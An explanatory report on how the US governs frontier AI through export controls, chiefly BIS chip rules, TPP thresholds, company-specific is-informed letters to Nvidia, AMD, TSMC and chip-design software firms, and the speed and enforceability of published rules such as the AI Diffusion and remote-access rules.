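# Licensing and export controls for frontier AI: how fast they can be imposed and whether they can be enforced

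## What export controls, licences and examinations require

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on many thousands of specialised chips. Governments that want to influence who gets these models, or the chips used to train them, have turned first to export controls, which legally require permission to send specified goods, software or technology to a foreign place or person. Some have also considered or adopted licences, which a developer would need before training or releasing a model even in its own country, and examinations, in which a government tests a model or inspects its developer before release.

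The United States has relied on export controls more than on any other measure, mostly on chips. It began with private letters to chip companies in August 2022 and a published chip rule that October, and by November 2026 it had moved on to computing power that foreign companies rent over a network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons for starting with hardware. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer, and computing power comes in units that can be counted. Algorithms, training data and finished models are much harder to detect, withhold or count.

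### The statute and the regulations

The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) made under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes its user or its use inside a single foreign country. The section also lets the President control what U.S. persons do anywhere in the world, but only in connection with a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military,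 security or intelligence services. The list does not name artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *§ 4811. Statement of policy* allows export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes them necessary.

An "item" can be a commodity, software or "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. A service is not an item. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS long advised companies that the regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no item. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in a third country without anyone exporting anything to it.

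### When a company needs a licence, and how BIS decides

An exporter starts by finding the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. Some chips and servers also fall under other entries, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine of those entries so that the chip controls would also apply to such items.

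Whether an exporter must apply for a licence depends on how the item is classified, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The simplest trigger for a licence requirement is the chip's destination. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that before November 2026, advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the relevant one here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered chips sent there more likely to be diverted to users or countries that the authorities had not approved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as an addition, with an exception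 for preapproved companies.

A company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another D:5 country can receive controlled chips only under a licence, wherever they are delivered. A Beijing company therefore cannot legally avoid the requirement by having a Dublin subsidiary place the order.

Use is the third trigger, and the November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies heavily on it. The rule requires a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" that chips will go to a data centre anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers. The rule also gets around the old advice about services by attaching the duty to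 the hardware. If a data-centre owner starts serving such customers, BIS treats the change in the chips' use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale doubt that BIS clearly has statutory authority for all of this.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it in writing. Some transactions that meet a trigger still go ahead without an application because the regulations contain standing licence exceptions.

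When a company must apply for a licence, the review policy sets how BIS decides the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application individually. News reports often confuse the licence requirement with the review policy, which can be badly misleading. In January 2026, BIS opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that the chip still needed a licence. For chips below certain performance limits, BIS had replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but only for shipments from the United States. The presumption of denial still applied to the same chips shipped to China from a third country.

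A licence requirement constrains sellers somewhat even under a generous review policy, because they must delay the sale until BIS decides, and BIS controls how long that takes.

### Exports that never leave the country

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, because that person could carry the knowledge abroad. This is called a "deemed export", and its destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada.

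Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals technology or source code, or discussing it with them, counts as release even if no file is handed over. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot readily read. A company can therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program but still need a licence before showing that employee how it works.

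AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. In January 2025 BIS created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It removed the entry in November 2026. A customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet receives neither weights nor source code. How export controls apply to this kind of access is unsettled, and the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models falls in this area.

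### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US export regulations to these chips even when they go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer without entering the United States.

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule, and paragraph (h) covers advanced computing. The product must be on the list of advanced chips, computers and related technology. It must also either be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as American chip-design software, or come from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. A plant also qualifies if just one "major component" is such a direct product. That phrase is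 defined to cover any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine built from listed American technology is enough.

The rule also has a destination condition, which in the November 2024 text covered listed country groups and companies from D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they were located. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 changes kept the worldwide scope. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a covered chip stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

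All this makes the chip "subject to the EAR", meaning that it falls under American jurisdiction, but whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and use. If TSMC makes two identical Nvidia chips, the one going to a buyer in Shanghai needs a licence, while the one going to a German company's data centre in Frankfurt ordinarily doesn't, because Germany is in none of the restricted groups. The Frankfurt chip still remains under American jurisdiction. If its owner later rents enough capacity to Chinese companies, the owner needs permission from the US government, even though it never dealt with an American exporter.

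### Measuring a chip

BIS draws its lines with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the control list, as Compute Law Blog reproduces it, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers' data sheets usually count this as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Including it stops a designer from gaining by changing the number format. For example, a chip that runs 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of its 8-bit arithmetic has the same TPP in both formats.

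The fastest version of the Nvidia H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, has a commonly quoted peak of about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros, which TPP excludes. The dense figure equals 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. This roughly matches a TechCrunch calculation, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

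The main threshold in paragraph 3A090.a is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because a buyer could wire together many small chips to match one large one. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it falls under the same paragraph as the H100 despite having about an eighth of the H100's TPP. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker chips, including those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92.

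Other parts of the regulations use the same unit. The January 2026 review policy for China applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100's TPP of 15,800 is below the first limit, although Compute Law Blog puts the chip above those limits. The November 2026 rule on data centres adds up the TPP of all the chips that serve restricted customers, and requires a licence if the total exceeds 12 million.

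### What each instrument can stop

An export control can stop a chip, a program or technical knowledge from reaching a foreign place or person. It binds the exporter, and under the American rules it also binds foreigners who later hold the item. It cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model in Texas and selling it to Americans, because neither step is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

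A licence to develop or release a model would fill that gap. It binds developers on a government's own territory, and the government can extend it to foreign developers who want to sell there. It has no direct force against developers who neither operate nor sell there. ECRA's power over exports does not include general authority to require such a licence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari describes. These duties are not a licence, because a developer can owe them without waiting for a permit.

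An examination provides information about a model, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. It can stop a release only if a law or agreement makes permission depend on the result. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment because developers have agreed to it, and Ansari points out that this arrangement provides no remedy if a developer stops cooperating. A statute could make the same tests compulsory for every developer it covered, but companies would still decide whether to release their models unless the statute also included a power to refuse permission.

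### How to judge speed and enforceability

Speed has three parts. Time to decide runs from when officials learn of a problem to when the government decides to act. Time to bind runs from that decision to the day companies must obey. The third part is how long the control then lasts.

A rule's publication date is a poor guide to when companies must comply or whether the rule will be enforced. BIS filed the remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS could move so fast because it used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule applied to new shipments immediately, but data centres already serving restricted customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. On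 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, some 22 months after publication, but the worldwide licensing scheme never went into operation.

Enforceability also has three parts: whether anyone detects a breach, whether the government can punish someone within its reach, and whether the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere.

Ansari argues that the chip controls assume abilities they do not provide, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale and detecting diversion through third countries. Punishment is easier when the offender has something to lose. Nvidia has American offices and assets. TSMC depends on American machines and customers, so the threat of being cut off can deter it even in Taiwan. A shell company set up to forward one shipment of servers has no such assets or ties, and its owners may live where no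 American court can summon them. Even if enforcement is perfect, a buyer who cannot import an H100 may still rent one abroad, buy a Chinese chip, or download a model that somebody else has already trained.

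## Letters that impose controls on one company

BIS can control a chip without publishing anything, by writing to the company that sells it. In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named items, customers or uses, and the company must comply on receipt. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022 and again in April 2025, to TSMC in November 2024, and to three suppliers of chip-design software in May 2025. Anthropic received a letter about its models in June 2026.

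### How a letter creates a legal duty

Clauses in several sections of the EAR let BIS send these letters. For chips, the most important clause is paragraph (b) of BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under it, BIS can inform a seller that it needs a licence if BIS concludes that there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item ending up in a use that the section restricts, such as running a supercomputer in China or making advanced chips there. The item can be anything subject to the EAR, including products that companies could until then ship to China without a licence.

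Paragraph (b) of BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* gives BIS the same power over items that might reach military intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries. Applications under that section face a presumption of denial. § 744.21 deals with other military uses. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, already had a nearly identical clause for nuclear uses in 2001.

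Under § 744.23, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. A phone call is enough if BIS follows it with a signed letter within two working days.

BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or invite comments before sending a letter, because the letter applies an already published regulation to one company. ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. A company that thinks BIS has its facts wrong therefore has no comment period in which to object and cannot use that Act to challenge the letter in court.

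The same clause also lets BIS inform people publicly, through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In October 2022 BIS used such a notice to tell Americans that they needed a licence to support certain chip production in China (BIS, 2022).

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) notes that BIS treats a breach of an is-informed letter like a breach of any other licence requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) describes BIS guidance on two milder kinds of letter, "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which alert a company to a risky foreign customer and leave it to look into the warning signs.

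The public usually learns of an is-informed letter when the recipient tells its shareholders. Nvidia disclosed its 2025 letter on a Form 8-K, which American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report significant events. It reported the letter under item 8.01, "Other Events", which covers news that a company considers important but that the form does not otherwise require it to report. A privately held company, or one that sells little of the product its letter covers, may never mention the letter. BIS also keeps information about licence applications confidential unless senior Commerce officials approve its release. Outsiders therefore cannot count the letters or check how many recipients obeyed them.

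BIS withdraws a letter by sending another one. It can instead leave the licence requirement in place and start approving applications, as it did for Nvidia in the summer of 2025.

### Nvidia and AMD in August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the filing in which Nvidia disclosed this. The requirement also covered complete systems containing either chip. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, it extended to any future Nvidia chip that at least matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, so BIS had in effect set a performance threshold for one company. BIS told Nvidia that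 it was acting because of the risk of military use.

Nvidia made the news public on 31 August and warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD reported restrictions on its own chips the same evening (Fortune, 2022). Nvidia soon had to file again because the government had granted temporary authorisations for work on the H100, which the first notice had put at risk (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*, update). A comment period might have caught the problem beforehand.

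BIS announced its industry-wide chip rule on 7 October, 42 days after it informed Nvidia, so the letters served as a stopgap while officials finished the rule. The trade-measures database entry *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia*, from Global Trade Alert, lists Nvidia's requirement as specific to the firm and gives no revocation date.

### TSMC in November 2024

The TSMC case is the least well documented, because neither side disclosed the letter. The Reuters report *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (Freifeld and Potkin, 2024) relied on one person familiar with the matter, who said the Commerce Department had written to TSMC about chips made for Chinese customers with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes and used to power AI accelerators or graphics processors. (The industry labels generations of manufacturing in nanometres, and smaller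 is newer.) TSMC had to stop shipping on Monday 11 November.

According to The Bamboo Works' *U.S. asks TSMC to halt AI chip shipments to China*, TSMC notified the affected customers, and both TSMC and the department declined to comment. A few weeks earlier, TSMC had told the department that one of its chips had turned up at Huawei. Because this letter went to a manufacturer instead of a chip designer, it could stop the products of many Chinese design firms at once. It also worked on a company based in Taiwan.

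### The H20 letter, its cost and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, to stay within the published limits. Its commonly quoted peak of 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368, just under the lower chip threshold of 2,400 in paragraph 3A090.b. But TPP measures only arithmetic, not how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and a supercomputer needs thousands of chips that do both well. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the concern was about the H20's fast connections.

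According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or parents there. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed the requirement the next day.

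BIS used the letter to control something its published formula did not measure. It could have amended the formula instead, but that would have meant drafting a rule that applied to every chip maker.

Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was $4.5 billion, as Nvidia (2025) reported in its first-quarter results. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth afterward. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter, according to Inquirer's *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company could not sell or repurpose the stock, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Nvidia later sold some H20s outside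 China and released $180 million of the money it had set aside, according to Nvidia's (2025) second-quarter results.

AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip. It predicted charges of up to $800 million. AMD (2025) reported a charge of about that size for a quarter when it had an operating loss of $134 million.

The government then reversed its position. On 15 July Nvidia announced that it was applying for H20 licences again and that officials had assured it of approval. They gave this assurance before reviewing any of the applications. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which identifies § 744.23(b) as the basis for the April letters, connects the reversal to a framework agreement in which China resumed licences for rare earth minerals and the United States eased some of its own controls. The ordinary review policy for China in § 744.23 was a presumption of denial, with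 case-by-case review in some circumstances, such as when a foreign product outside American jurisdiction did the same job.

Officials began reviewing licence applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). They granted licences for some Chinese customers in August, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August. Officials had also said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, according to the company filing that Capital Brief quotes. They had published no regulation requiring this payment, and Nvidia warned investors that it could lead to litigation, according to Fortune (2025). The warning is understandable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging fees for licence applications. AMD's applications were still under review in early August, according to HotHardware's *AMD Posts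 Record Q2 Earnings Despite Big Hit From Instinct Chip Export*.

### Chip-design software from May to July 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check a chip before a factory makes it. The market leaders are Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Siemens of Germany.

On 23 May 2025, BIS informed Cadence that it needed a licence for EDA software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere. BIS had determined that these shipments posed an unacceptable risk of military use, according to the filing that TipRanks quotes. Siemens executive Tony Hemmelgarn confirmed that his company received a letter of the same date (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). Synopsys got its letter six days later and suspended its financial forecasts that day (Synopsys, 2025). Its shares lost more than 10% over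 two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect. Synopsys learned of this from a second letter (Synopsys, 2025), and Cadence disclosed it in a filing quoted by TipRanks. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS lifted similar requirements on energy companies at about the same time.

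| Recipient and item | Informed | Duty began | Cost to the company | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: A100, H100 | 26 August 2022 | Same day | Up to $400 million in sales at risk | Industry-wide rule after 42 days | WorldECR, Fortune |
| AMD: AI chips | Disclosed 31 August 2022 | Not public | No sum reported | The same rule | Fortune |
| TSMC: AI chips, 7 nm and below | Not public | 11 November 2024 | Not public | No public withdrawal | Freifeld and Potkin |
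| Nvidia: H20 | 9 April 2025 | Same day | $4.5 billion charge; $2.5 billion of chips unshipped | First licences in August 2025, about four months later | Nvidia, Nvidia |
| AMD: MI308 | Disclosed mid-April 2025 | April 2025 | About $800 million charge | Applications under review in August 2025 | AMD |
| Cadence: EDA software | 23 May 2025 | Same day | No sum reported | Withdrawn after 40 days | TipRanks, TipRanks |
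| Siemens: EDA software | Letter dated 23 May 2025 | May 2025 | No sum reported | Withdrawn by 3 July 2025 | Hemmelgarn |
| Synopsys: EDA software | 29 May 2025 | Same day | Forecasts suspended | Withdrawn after 34 days | Synopsys, Synopsys |

### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials have explained why they restricted particular products more readily than why they did it by letter. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, when the two companies disclosed the April 2025 requirements, a Commerce spokesperson confirmed them and cited the President's directive to safeguard national and economic security. That reason would have justified a published rule as well as it did a letter.

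*Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, suggests that BIS probably chose letters in April 2025 to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while it worked out a new policy. If BIS announces a restriction in advance, customers can place large orders before it takes effect.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the 72 days between the start of its quarter and the letter, or about $64 million a day. At that pace, it would have sold roughly another $3.8 billion worth during a 60-day comment period, and probably more if buyers had rushed. This somewhat overstates the letter's advantage, because an interim final rule would also have avoided that wait. Compared with an interim rule, a letter saves the time it takes to draft a rule that fits a whole industry.

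The letters appear to have worked on the companies that received them. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter after the April letter. BIS did not need inspectors to stop Nvidia's direct sales, because Nvidia is a publicly traded company with a lot to lose from breaking the rules.

A letter does not speed up the decision to act. Several members of Congress had called for restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip by early February 2025, but BIS did not act until April. Although its letter took effect immediately, the decision took at least two months, during which Nvidia kept selling the chip legally.

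### Uneven, unpublished and easy to trade away

Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, described the industry's main complaint in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). BIS does not always write to a recipient's competitors, so one company may have to stop selling to China while another keeps selling a similar product there. She added that the items in the letters were not on the control list. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had also objected.

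A letter can restrict one company but not its competitor, even when BIS means to cover a whole market. For six days, Cadence needed a licence under its letter for chip-design software while Synopsys had no letter. Section 744.23 still prohibits a company without a letter from supplying an item that it knows is for a restricted use, but BIS then has to show what the company knew. If the company has a letter, BIS only has to show that it shipped without a licence.

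Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether BIS is staying within its powers. Section 744.23(b) lets it require a licence for a specific export "to a certain end-user", but the H20 letter applied to every buyer in China. Kirkland & Ellis called the 2025 software letters novel because they named a whole country instead of particular entities, although Nvidia's 2022 letter had already covered all exports of two chips to China and Russia. A court might accept that any buyer in China is risky enough to justify a licence requirement, but the chip companies complied and applied for licences, which left the question open.

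The software letters also raise doubts about the reasons BIS gives. BIS told Cadence that the shipments posed an unacceptable risk of military use. The consultancy Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports that Washington lifted it while carrying out a trade deal. Nothing suggests that the Chinese military's interest in chip design fell during the 40 days the ban lasted. Either the risk was never the main reason for the letters, or the government decided to accept it in return for rare earths.

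This is defensible as bargaining, since the restriction hurt China's chip designers and the government could impose or lift it in a day. It is a poor way to keep a dangerous technology from another country, though, because that country learns it can get the restriction lifted by making concessions. Publishing a rule gives only limited protection against its being abandoned, as the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule showed, but it leaves a text that competitors, Congress and foreign governments can compare with what BIS does next. If BIS imposes the restriction by letter, they may not know it existed.

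## Published chip rules and the handling of licence applications

A published rule binds every company that sells a controlled chip, including sellers unknown to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while a letter binds only its recipient. A rule takes longer to produce, but public consultation rarely causes the delay, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets BIS skip it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a path for H200 sales to China, took effect on its publication date without a comment period.

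Drafting takes most of the time. Officials have to write definitions that fit every company's products, work out what else those definitions would cover, and agree on the text with other departments. The White House budget office also reviews rules that count as "significant", as the H200 rule did. Departments may disagree about whether to have a rule at all. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule of November 2026, and WilmerHale took this as a sign of a split inside the government.

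The table lists the main published rules and how long companies had between each rule's release and the start of their duties.

| Rule | Issued | Duty began | Interval | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for chips | 14 days | In force, as amended |
| Revised thresholds | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 (23 October for Nvidia) | 31 days (6 for Nvidia) | In force, as amended |
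| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Due 15 May 2025; never enforced | 122 days planned | Dropped 13 May 2025; rescinded 19 November 2026 |
| Affiliates rule | 30 September 2025 | At once | None | Suspended from 10 November 2025 through 10 January 2027 |
| H200 review policy | 13 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 2 days | In force |
| Remote-access rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 days | In force; 90 days for data centres already serving restricted customers |

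### Chips built to fit the thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a version of the H100 with a slower data link, followed.

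BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. This covered the A800, whose TPP is about 5,000. BIS had planned to give companies a month's notice, but on 23 October it told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips, which left no time for last-minute sales. By then Nvidia had been free to sell the A800 in China for nearly a year.

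Nvidia responded with the H20. A published formula makes such redesigns easy because designers can calculate exactly how much performance they have to remove. The thresholds still sharply limit the performance Chinese buyers can get, since the H20's TPP is only about 15% of the H100's.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing scheme would have sorted countries into three tiers, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* explains. Nineteen low-risk destinations could have bought chips more or less freely, and 25 embargoed ones, including China, could have bought effectively none. Every other country could have received chips up to a limit, which for most was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

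Data-centre companies could apply for a standing approval instead of a separate licence for each shipment. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the now-rescinded rule created two kinds of this approval, called "universal" and "national" validated end user status. A company with universal status could have built data centres in many countries, within limits on the share of its computing power in each region. A company with national status would have had a cap on its chips in each country. Both would have had to meet security conditions.

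The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer would have had to check whether it needed a licence to keep a copy of such a model on a server in Brazil, as it would to send chips there. The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a foreign company that trained a large model on American chips could have needed a US licence to send its own model abroad. Weights published for anyone to download were exempt.

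The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. Companies had four months to prepare, so the next administration could decide whether the rule would ever apply. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) gives BIS's reasons for dropping it: the burden on industry, tension with partner countries that the rule had put in a second tier, and harm to American innovation. Several prominent technology companies had complained that the rule held back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

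Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked, but the diversion problem remained. In November 2026 the same administration singled out five countries as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore, and all five had been in the middle tier.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, stopped the rule by telling enforcement officials not to apply it. Replacing it was much harder. He promised a new approach in May 2025, but by April 2026 the Commerce Department had withdrawn its latest attempt, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published by TTNews.

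### The affiliates rule

BIS's Entity List names foreign parties one by one, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule extended a listed owner's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that indirect holdings count and that listed owners' holdings are added together. If one listed company owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor falls under the rule. Owners on the list of military end users or on certain sanctions lists also count.

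Days after BIS published the rule, China launched a broad programme to limit American access to rare-earth magnets and cited the rule as part of its justification. People who spoke to Bloomberg said career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, although a person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this.

The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States suspended it in exchange for Beijing suspending its export restrictions on rare earths. The first suspension was for a year, and on 9 November 2026 BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also expires. The requirements will then return unless BIS acts again.

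BIS's exemption from public comment lets it suspend rules quickly as well as impose them. It used the exemption for this extension too, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes, and put off considering the comments companies had sent on the original rule.

While the suspension lasts, BIS must list subsidiaries by name to restrict them. By late July 2026, it had added no one to the Entity List for more than nine months, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. BIS added 465 entries in 2023.

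### The H200, from announcement to shipment

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule 36 days later and announced it in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X is much closer. Its commonly quoted peak of 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is about 6,000. BIS appears to have set the limits just above the AMD chip's figures. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS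 published the rule, which stops companies from designing new chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20 under earlier rules.

The applicant then has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must also certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS's stated aim was to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding that of the United States.

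The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. An application that includes neither the certification nor a commitment to provide it before export still faces a presumption of denial.

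Before export, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must test a sample from each batch in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance to 25% at the same time. An import tariff gives the government a share of each sale without directly taxing the export, which avoids the most obvious legal objection to the 15% payment it had sought on H20 sales.

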